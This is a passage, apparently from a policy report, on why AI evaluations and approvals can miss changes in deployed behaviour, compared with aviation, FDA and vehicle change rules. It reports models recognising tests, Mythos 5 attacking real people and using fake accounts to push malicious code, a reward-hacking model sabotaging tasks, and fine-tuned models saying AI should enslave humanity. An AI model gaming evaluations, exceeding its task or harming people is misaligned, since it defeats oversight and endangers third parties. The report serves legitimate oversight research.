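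Even a small chance of picking a less likely word adds up over a long answer. If the most likely word has a 99 percent chance of being picked at each of 500 steps, the chance that the model picks it every time is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. Most of the resulting differences are only in wording. But if the model could easily either refuse a request or comply with it, one early word can determine which it does.

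An evaluator therefore has to estimate how often a model does something, and that estimate has a margin of error. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, gives the example of a study in which a model's rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4 to 0.9 percent after further training. The rate more than doubles, but with 1,000 answers from each version, the increase would be from four misaligned answers to nine, which could easily be chance. The study would need about 2,000 independent answers from each version for a gap of that size to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

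Kaplan recommends a *null test*, in which the evaluator compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model. Any difference between them is noise. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test in 2023 and found that answers from the same version differed in 2.8 percent of cases in one comparison and 7.0 percent in another. Most published studies of drift leave this step out, so readers can't tell how much of a reported change is noise.

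A model's answers to the same prompt usually vary even when its temperature is set to zero, which ought to make them identical. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. In arithmetic that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. If the computer adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

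Other customers' traffic can affect an evaluator's results, because a server saves time by handling several customers' requests together in a *batch*. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it can change the order of additions in the model's calculations, and therefore the rounding. When two tokens have almost the same score, the rounding may decide between them, and everything after that token may be different. In a September 2025 passage quoted by Willison, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified varying load as the main reason that most services give inconsistent answers at zero temperature.

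Thinking Machines sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a model 1,000 times at zero temperature and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the software so that the additions no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were the same. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) puts the extra computing needed for full repeatability at about 34 percent.

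Making a model's answers repeatable might be worthwhile when investigators want to reproduce an incident exactly. Evaluators would still need many test questions, because a model that always gives the same answer to one wording may answer a slightly different wording differently. Repeated stall tests on an aircraft also vary a little, but engineers can average speeds of 109 and 111 knots. Averaging is not useful for a model that complies with a request half the time if one compliant answer is enough to do harm.

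### Faults in serving the model

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Three separate faults in the systems that ran the models caused the problem, though the complaints looked at first like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). One fault sent some requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into some answers, and the third made the software choose poor tokens more often than it should have. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reported that Anthropic admitted it had taken too long to notice the problems.

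The routing fault lasted from 5 August until 4 September and got worse from 29 August. It affected under 1 percent of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model at first, and 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues* repeats the 16 percent figure. If 0.8 percent of requests were misrouted at random, an evaluator who asked 100 questions in early August had about a 45 percent chance of having none misrouted. The real fault was less evenly spread, because a user who had reached a wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Some customers therefore got much worse service than the average suggested.

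In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic wrote that it never lowers a model's quality because of demand or server load. Many users had suspected that it did, and they had no way to check. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and each needs its own software, which can contain faults. An authority that had examined the weights, or even tested the model thoroughly in July, would have learned nothing about these faults.

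### The equipment around the model

An evaluator needs a *harness* to run a test that takes many steps. This software shows the model its situation, carries out the model's moves and controls how much of its earlier work the model can use. Changing the harness can affect the result more than switching to a new version of the model does.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved 100 percent with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one. Mowshowitz ("Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb", November 2026) quotes these figures from ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test. Faisal (*ARC Prize 2026*, 2026) also notes that the perfect score required the adapted harness.

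ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, tested in September, scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with an adapted one. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the adapted harness also preserves its internal reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can go on using them. The run with the adapted harness also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

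Developers also let users choose how much a model reasons before it acts. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6 percent at medium effort to 62.7 percent at maximum effort. With the adapted harness, it scored above 98 percent at every level from medium up. Changing the harness added 37 points at the best settings, while moving from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 added fewer than eight on the standard harness.

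OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported the score of 99.9 percent. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) is more skeptical, but its headline overstates the case a little, since a harness can't solve puzzles without a model. The score belongs to the two together, and a buyer should care most about the combination they will use. Someone testing for a dangerous ability should look for the harness that gets the most out of the model, because a determined criminal will do the same. If an evaluator used a poor harness and found that a model couldn't carry out a cyberattack, the model might still be able to do so with a better one.

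Ordinary chat products also behave differently from the bare model. Kirgis and colleagues ran their 14 conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, using both the API and the ChatGPT website for each. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as on the website, and it referred users to outside help 40 times more often on the website. With GPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the website was worse. Because the gap differs between models, an evaluator can't correct for it by adjusting every API result by the same amount.

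OpenAI offered these API versions so that people could evaluate the models in ChatGPT. Kirgis and colleagues had to copy messages into the website by hand, so their study is small. Most researchers use the API to avoid this work. The study's human graders also agreed only moderately with each other, but the main results held whichever grader the researchers used. These results show that a test of the model may not reveal how the deployed system behaves, even when the developer intends the two to match.

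An aircraft's stall speed depends on its flap setting, and the FAA can ask for a figure at every setting because there are only a handful. But an AI developer may have thousands of business customers, each giving the model its own instructions and tools.

### When a model recognises a test

An aircraft does not fly better because an FAA pilot is in the cockpit, but some Volkswagen cars ran cleaner when they were being tested. In 2015 American regulators revealed that the company had written software that detected an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because its training data contain a lot of text about AI evaluations and because developers train it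 on tasks that resemble them.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. Each model classified 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 of which came from evaluations. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, so even the best ranked about one pair in nine wrong. Among the commercial developers' models, the newest in each family did best.

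The models tended to judge a record partly by the style of the AI that had written its answers, which accounted for 11 percent of the variation in their judgements. Li and colleagues also measured only what models can do when asked, and a model could have this ability without ever using it.

Some models consider, unprompted, whether they are being evaluated. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model did so in 96 percent of the runs. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, attributes this figure to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

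In 96 percent of runs, the model considered that it might be in a test, which leaves few runs in which it did not. Suppose it had completed 10,000 runs without a failure. By the 3/n rule for clean tests, this would normally support a failure rate of at most 0.03 percent. But the model would have considered a test in all but 400 of those runs, and those 400 alone support a limit of only 0.75 percent. Even they are doubtful evidence, since a model may recognise a test without putting it into words. The 96 percent figure does not show that the model decided it was in a test, behaved better because of it, or behaves worse with customers. If it considered the same possibility in 96 percent of ordinary conversations, it would not be telling tests and ordinary use apart.

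Experiments on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test have given mixed results. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied how models' own values bias their answers. When the researchers told the models that a prompt was part of an evaluation, the bias fell greatly in almost all of them, so an obvious test would have understated the problem. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Abdelnabi and Salem changed models' behaviour by strengthening or weakening internal signals associated with tests, but the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models. By contrast, Kaplan cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they stated that they were being tested.

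How often models mention tests also depends on the test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found an extremely low rate in its own evaluations, though the researchers thought models were sometimes aware of being tested without revealing it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) supports that suspicion. It examined six models whose weights are public and found an internal distinction between evaluation and real use in all of them. The 96 percent from one AISI test therefore can't be assumed to hold for Mythos 5.2 in general, let alone for all frontier models.

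A model that believes it is in a test may also behave worse. In July 2026 AISI gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with a real internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

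Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. This mistake doesn't explain all of the attacks, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as evidence of a real failure even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

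Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may be better at recognising the test, and an evaluator who sees only the improved result cannot tell which explanation is right.

Anthropic tries to measure from a model's internals whether it recognizes a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a reviewing system linked internal signs of test awareness to a specific choice the model made in 43 percent of Anthropic's audit records for Mythos 5.2 and 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. These percentages are not comparable with AISI's 96 percent, which counted runs in which the model merely considered that it might be in a test. cheema complains that Anthropic offers hardly any estimate of whether the awareness made the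 model's choices better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Kaplan mentions one outside group that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. That is probably the right response when a model passes a test and its awareness of being tested might explain why. Such awareness casts less doubt on a failing result, and none on a test of whether the model can solve a problem, unless the model has some reason to hide what it can do.

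### Memory, tools and further training

Customers also change the system by using it, because many chatbots now keep notes about each user. Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and gave models either the conversations or a summary like one a memory feature would store. The summaries generally increased the models' tendency to agree with the user, by 45 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A standard evaluation would miss this effect because it starts every conversation with an empty memory.

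Kirgis and colleagues could not test memory, but they suspected it might contribute to a chatbot reinforcing delusions. With memory on, a product with 500 million users is in some sense 500 million slightly different systems. The weights stay fixed, but memory makes the system more like the continually learning components that the FAA is not yet ready to approve.

Tools change what a model can do and sometimes how it behaves. In a 2025 experiment that Kaplan describes, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during training and then misbehaved in ways unrelated to coding, including sabotage. Further safety training on chat-style questions made the model behave well in chat tests, so an authority that tested it only by asking questions would have passed it. But it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools.

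AISI's hacking exercise is weaker evidence on this point because it had no matching runs without internet access. That access may not have made Mythos 5 more willing to attack people, but without it the attacks would not have reached anyone outside. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its generally available models, so a customer cannot infer from the nine runs how often Claude Fable 5 would do the same.

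Customers can also retrain some models on their own data, which is called *fine-tuning*. The effects may spread far beyond the subject of the new data. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user about them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humanity, while the original model gave none. The effect mostly disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security class.

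Later work found smaller effects in other models. Kaplan cites a study by Dickson (2025) of nine open models, in which the same kind of training raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0.07 to 0.68 percent. The rate doubled when the researcher asked for answers in a structured data format. Training on insecure code had little effect on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, but training on bad medical advice made one of them misaligned. Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals.

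In his own experiment, Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful from none to all. He then tested whether the models would seek resources they didn't need, accept human oversight and refuse harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B, which answers without a separate reasoning stage, did steadily worse on these tests as the share of harmful advice grew.

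Qwen3.5-9B can reason before it answers. When it did, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on good advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful, and the change showed clearly only at 90 percent. But readings of its internal state shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice rose, and when Kaplan switched the reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse too. A few hundred tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the shift, and even meaningless filler text in their place seemed to hide some of it. The reasoning was about as well behaved as the answers, so he found no sign that the model was disguising bad intentions.

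A customer can shorten the reasoning or turn it off to save money, so a model could pass its tests at the usual setting and fail at a cheaper one. Kaplan's result comes from two small models that were deliberately retrained, and it may not hold for larger ones. Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a larger Qwen model on similar advice, and it still gave misaligned answers with its reasoning switched on. Kaplan also found that a single average over all his questions would have missed the change, because it was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour.

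The table lists these sources of variation. "Fixing the version" means keeping the same weights.

| Source of variation | Does fixing the version remove it? | Evidence that would detect it | Nearest aircraft equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's updates | Yes, if the product's name refers to one version | The same questions before and after, with a null test for comparison | The manufacturer modifies the design |
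| Random sampling | No | Many answers to each question, reported as a rate with its error | Scatter between repeated stall tests |
| Rounding that depends on the batch | No, unless the serving software also prevents it | Identical requests at zero temperature while the server is quiet and busy | Small changes in the air between flights |
| Serving faults | No | Regular checks on every type of server that customers use | Poor maintenance of an aircraft with a sound design |
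| Harness, instructions and reasoning effort | No | Tests in the customers' setup and in the strongest one available | Different positions of the flaps |
| Test recognition | No | Comparison of test results with records of real use; tests that look more or less realistic | None; Volkswagen's emissions software is closer |
| Memory | No | Tests that start with realistic notes about a user | Wear and repairs that make each aircraft different |
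| New tools | No | Agent tasks with the same tools, in strong isolation | An airline fits new equipment |
| Further training by customers | Yes, but only by forbidding it, since it creates new weights | Broad tests after narrow training, with reasoning on and off | Another company alters the approved design |

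## How can an approval stay valid when the model changes?

Aircraft manufacturers keep changing their designs for decades after certification. Aviation authorities sort these changes by how much of the old evidence they affect, and require new evidence only where the old no longer applies. AI developers change their products far more often and know much less about what each change will affect.

### Changing a certified aircraft

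Section 21.93 of the American aviation rules, in the online eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, divides design changes into two classes. A *minor change* has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that bears on airworthiness. All other changes are *major*. A company can make minor changes under a procedure the FAA has accepted, without first sending the agency any data. For a major change, it must supply data, show that the change and the areas it affects comply with the rules, and certify this in writing. Another firm that wants to make a major change to the design needs a *supplemental type certificate*, which requires the same kind of investigation and testing as an original certificate.

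Under section 21.101, the changed areas must normally meet the rules in force when the company applies for the change, even if the original aircraft met older ones. The company may use older rules if the FAA finds that the change is not significant, or that the newer rule would be impractical or add little safety. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft does not keep its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions used to certify it no longer hold. If the change is so extensive that most of the old evidence no longer applies, the company needs a new type certificate.

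The FAA adds small changes together when it decides whether a modified aircraft must meet newer rules. In an example from its *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), a company proposes to increase an aircraft's weight by 5 percent, after earlier increases of 4 and 3 percent that did not make newer rules apply. The FAA treats the proposal as an increase of about 12 percent. The agency also ignores names when it classifies a change, so keeping the old model number doesn't make a change insignificant. An AI authority would need both principles, because developers often make many small updates under one product name.

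The hardest step is working out what a change affects. If a company adds a fuel tank and a fuel-conditioning unit, the whole fuel system may need re-examination, including the unchanged tanks. Boeing's handling of the unchanged sensors that fed MCAS shows how this step can fail. In 2020 Congress told the FAA to revisit its rules for changed aircraft. In July 2026 the FAA's advisory committee was still recommending that the agency define "assumptions used for certification" and publish a systematic method for finding affected areas, according to the FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026).

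The certificate holder must also report certain failures and defects that appear in service, such as those that cause fires or interfere with the flight controls. The rule that ARSA reprints gives the company 24 hours to report a failure after determining that it occurred, so a slow internal investigation delays the report.

If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that other aircraft of the same design are likely to share, it issues an *airworthiness directive*. The directive may require inspections, repairs or limits on how operators use the aircraft. Anyone who operates the aircraft must comply, and each flight without compliance is a separate violation, according to the eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*. An operator can propose a different remedy but needs the FAA's approval to use it. If correcting the unsafe condition requires a new design, the manufacturer must submit one when the FAA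 asks and, once the FAA approves it, make the details available to every operator.

### Medical devices: approving the changes in advance

The FDA normally requires a new submission when a manufacturer significantly changes a medical device. Makers of AI devices want to retrain them more often than this comfortably allows, so in 2022 Congress wrote into law the *predetermined change control plan*. The details are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025. The procedure has five steps:

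1. The manufacturer submits a plan along with the device. The plan lists specific future changes, describes the data, retraining and tests for each, sets the pass marks, and assesses the benefits and risks.
2. The FDA reviews the plan and authorises it together with the device.
3. When the manufacturer wants to make a listed change, it follows the agreed procedure.
4. If the new version passes, the manufacturer records the change, updates the labelling as the plan specifies and releases the version without a new submission.
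5. If the version fails, or the change is not on the list, the manufacturer will probably need a new submission.

Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seek to have it seized.

Imvaria, a Californian company, used such a plan to update Fibresolve, which looks for a lung-scarring disease in chest scans. The first version used only the scan. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, or the first version's method if those are missing. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The new version found 37 of the 83 and the old one 34. The plan required evidence that the new version was less than ten percentage points worse, and the results easily met that requirement.

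Ten points is a generous margin for a device that originally found only 41 percent of cases. If each version only had to come within ten points of the one before, several updates could add up to a much larger drop. Fibresolve's plan guards against this by also requiring each version to meet the original device's accuracy targets.

Few AI medical devices have a predetermined change control plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found plans for only 43 (5.4 percent) of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. They concluded that manufacturers face barriers nobody has yet identified, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Another study, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found plans for 28 (16.7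 percent) of 168 devices authorised in 2024. The two studies evidently used different lists of devices.

A plan works best when the manufacturer can describe the next change and name a test for it. For example, a manufacturer can plan to add lung capacity as an input and test the model again on a specified group of patients. A developer can't write such a plan for training a more capable general assistant, because it can't say beforehand which abilities will change. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI by June 2026, so the method appears untested on products like chatbots.

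### Vehicles: approving the company's update process

UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, governs software updates to road vehicles. The European Union has applied it to all new vehicles since July 2024. The approval authority audits how the manufacturer manages updates, then issues a certificate that lasts up to three years.

Before each update, the manufacturer must work out which vehicles will receive it, whether it is compatible with their other software, and whether it affects any system that an authority has approved, such as the brakes. If the update could affect an approved system's compliance, the manufacturer applies for an extended or new approval. Otherwise it records its reasoning and releases the update. The manufacturer must protect every update from tampering, and if installation fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or to a safe state.

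The regulation also provides for an identification number for the software behind an approved function. The manufacturer must change the number whenever a software change leads to an extended or new approval. An inspector can read the number from the vehicle and check that it matches the approval.

The main weakness is that manufacturers decide which updates matter. If a manufacturer wrongly judges an update to be harmless, the authority may not hear of it until the next audit, if at all. The regulation doesn't require manufacturers to publish these decisions, so outsiders can't count how often a manufacturer seeks a new approval.

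A recall in the United States, which does not use this system, shows how fast a company can change a whole fleet. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because their driver-assistance software did too little to keep drivers attentive, and updated the software over the air. Four months later the American safety regulator began investigating whether the remedy was adequate, partly because cars that had received it had crashed.

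### The EU AI Act: foreseen and unforeseen changes

The EU AI Act covers many more kinds of product. Before a company sells a *high-risk* system, such as software that screens job applicants, it must show through a *conformity assessment* that the system meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a later change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Recital 128, in the Act's preamble, gives a new operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

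Under the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning in service do not count as substantial if the company planned them in advance and the original assessment covered them. This is close to the FDA's method, but the Act does not specify how precisely the company must describe the changes, and many companies will assess their own systems. A company could describe its planned changes so broadly that hardly any later change would count as substantial.

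No figures on use exist because the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

Many products also depend on a model that another company controls. Khan and Saeed (2026) point out in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that the developer of a general-purpose model may retrain it, which can change how a medical product behaves even if the hospital using it does nothing. The product's maker can reduce this risk only if the developer agrees to provide a fixed version and give advance notice before retiring it.

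The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a model developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training's computing power. But computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour changes. The fine-tuning on insecure code that made GPT-4o misaligned used only a tiny fraction of the computing power of its original training.

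### When developers say they will test again

Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, a developer must update its safety report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting a model's risks no longer holds. Those grounds could come from further training, new tools, more computing per answer, new kinds of use or a serious incident. If the developer changes the model deliberately, it should finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

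The Code also requires an updated report on the developer's most capable models at least every six months. A developer can skip the update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if it counts as similar to a model already shown to be safe. During development, the developer runs lighter tests at points it chooses in advance, such as after a certain amount of training.

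Early versions of developers' own policies set numerical triggers for new evaluations. The triggers were based on *effective computing power*, which counts improvements in training methods as well as extra computing. OpenAI's draft policy of December 2023 called for new evaluations whenever effective computing power more than doubled. In its policy of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate models after a sixfold increase or three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 used a fourfold increase or six months.

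Later versions leave more to judgement. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, significant changes in how it deploys an existing model (such as letting customers fine-tune it), and smaller updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in ability. But OpenAI can notice such gains only if it runs some less demanding test on every update. Anthropic's 2026 revision puts more weight on regular risk reports. In California, SB 53 requires a new public report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" model, but it does not define the phrase.

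The developers' policies mostly concern abilities that could cause a catastrophe, so an update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users might not trigger a full evaluation under any of them.

### Thirty thousand runs a month

Suppose an authority wants evidence that a model fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests of a certain kind. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 runs without a failure are enough for 95 percent confidence. If the developer updates the model every month and repeats the whole test each time, it needs 360,000 runs a year.

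The cost depends mostly on who checks the answers. At 10 cents a run with an automatic checker, a year's testing would cost $36,000, a very small expense for a frontier developer. If an expert spends ten minutes on each answer, a year's checking would take 60,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 33 people.

A good model can also fail the test by chance. A model that fails on 1 in 100,000 requests fails a tenth as often as the authority allows, but it has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 30,000 runs. With twelve updates a year, the developer should expect about three such false alarms. The authority could allow one failure in a longer test of about 47,000 runs, as long as it sets that rule before the test starts.

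The developer could save money by running only 3,000 tests on each update, but a clean result would then support a limit no lower than 1 in 1,000. For the rest of its confidence, the authority would have to rely on an argument that the update did not change the tested behaviour.

For some changes, this argument can be exact. If the old version fails on a fraction p of requests, and the two versions give different answers to a fraction d, then the new version's failure rate is at most

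p + d.

Suppose a developer rewrites the software that serves the model but keeps the same weights. The developer can remove the randomness from both systems, send them the same 30,000 requests and have a computer compare the answers. If all the answers match, d is probably below 1 in 10,000. Combined with the earlier test, this supports a limit of 2 in 10,000 for the new system, and no expert has to read the answers. The formula is useless for a retrained model because nearly every long answer will differ at least in wording, which puts d close to 1.

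An engineer who replaces an aircraft's hydraulic pump has a better argument that the approval still holds. The pump affects the rest of the aircraft through its pressure, flow, weight, heat, vibration and demand for power. If the new pump matches the old one in all these ways, the engineer has no reason to expect the wing to stall at a different speed. The engineer can list these connections because other engineers designed them and recorded them in drawings. The list may still miss something, as it did with MCAS, but investigators can find the missing connection and add it.

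Nobody has such a list for a neural network. Further training can adjust any of its billions of weights, and each weight may contribute to many kinds of answer. A developer that trains a model to keep accounts can't point to the weights responsible for refusing dangerous requests and show that they still work as before. Freezing the original weights and training a small add-on doesn't help, because the add-on alters the calculations that pass through the frozen part. Researchers in *interpretability*, who study what a network's internal calculations do, may one day be able to show this, but they can't yet trace behaviour well enough for an approval to depend on it.

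When testing for the most serious failures, an authority should treat new weights as a major change and repeat the full test. New instructions or tools also need tests. Comparing answers before and after a change is enough only if the change should leave every answer the same.

### Checks after approval

An authority has several other ways to find or limit changes in behaviour, including those that come from outside the weights.

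| Tool | Sources of variation it addresses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version identifiers | Updates under the same name | Serving faults, memory and customers' own instructions |
| Limits on permitted changes | New tools, weaker safeguards and fine-tuning by customers | Unexpected effects of permitted changes |
| Repeated unannounced tests | Random variation, serving faults, undisclosed updates and some test recognition | Rare failures |
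| Monitoring in use | Memory, customers' tools and instructions, and unusual requests | Harm the monitor cannot recognise, and use the developer cannot see |
| Incident reports | Rare, serious failures from any source | Gradual decline |
| Power to withdraw | Any source, once someone has found the fault | Copies outside the developer's control |

A version identifier should cover the standing instructions, safeguards and serving software as well as the weights. In 2023 OpenAI began attaching a "system fingerprint" to some answers so that customers could tell when the system running the model had changed. An authority could require a similar identifier and check it against the approved version, as vehicle inspectors can with a vehicle's software.

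The authority's staff would run unannounced tests through ordinary paid accounts, so that the developer could not prepare a special version for them. After the Volkswagen scandal, the EU began requiring each member country to check vehicles already on sale, at least one for every 40,000 registered the year before. AI tests would need to be much more frequent. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o after three days, and one test on a random day each month would have had only about a 10 percent chance of falling within those three days.

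Monitoring can find failures too rare to show up in any practical test. If a model answers 100 million requests a day and fails dangerously on 1 in 10 million, it will fail dangerously about ten times a day. But suppose an automatic monitor catches nine of those failures and also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless requests. Reviewers would have to find the nine among about 100,000 false alarms, so the developer would need a second, more accurate check before people looked at the flagged requests. Some customers also pay for the developer to keep no record of their requests, which limits any later investigation.

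Incident reports draw attention to the most serious failures. The EU's Code of Practice gives a developer two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious breach of cybersecurity, and ten for a death. Such reports are less useful for detecting gradual decline. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI, notes that the FDA's database of adverse events misses devices that slowly get worse, because this is not a reportable event.

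Recalls of AI medical devices suggest that the authority should watch most closely just after approval. The AHA's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that 60 of 950 AI devices the FDA had authorised by November 2024 had been recalled, and that about 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026, but this also hurts customers whose products stop working. When aviation authorities ground a defective aircraft, they sometimes let the operator fly it to a place that can repair it. The nearest equivalent for AI is to return customers to the last approved version, so developers should keep that version ready to run.

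### Weights that nobody can recall

A model with published weights is easier to keep constant, because a downloaded copy doesn't change unless its user changes it. But the developer can't monitor what happens on other people's computers, and a withdrawal would only stop new downloads from sites that cooperate.

Airworthiness directives also apply to products the manufacturer no longer controls. They work because aircraft are registered, need signed maintenance records and are hard to hide. A government could order companies and cloud services to stop using a dangerous model, and most would obey. But the people most likely to misuse it would keep their copies.

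An authority that approves published weights therefore has to consider what other people could turn them into. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its staff fine-tuned the larger one to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking, and concluded that it still did not reach the "High" level in the company's framework. The test was sensible, but its result may not last, because people will find better training methods and build better tools for the same weights.

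An authority could require developers to sell monitored access for several months before they publish the weights. This would reveal some faults while the developer could still withdraw the model. It would reveal much less about what people could do by retraining the model, so the developer would still have to try retraining it before publication.
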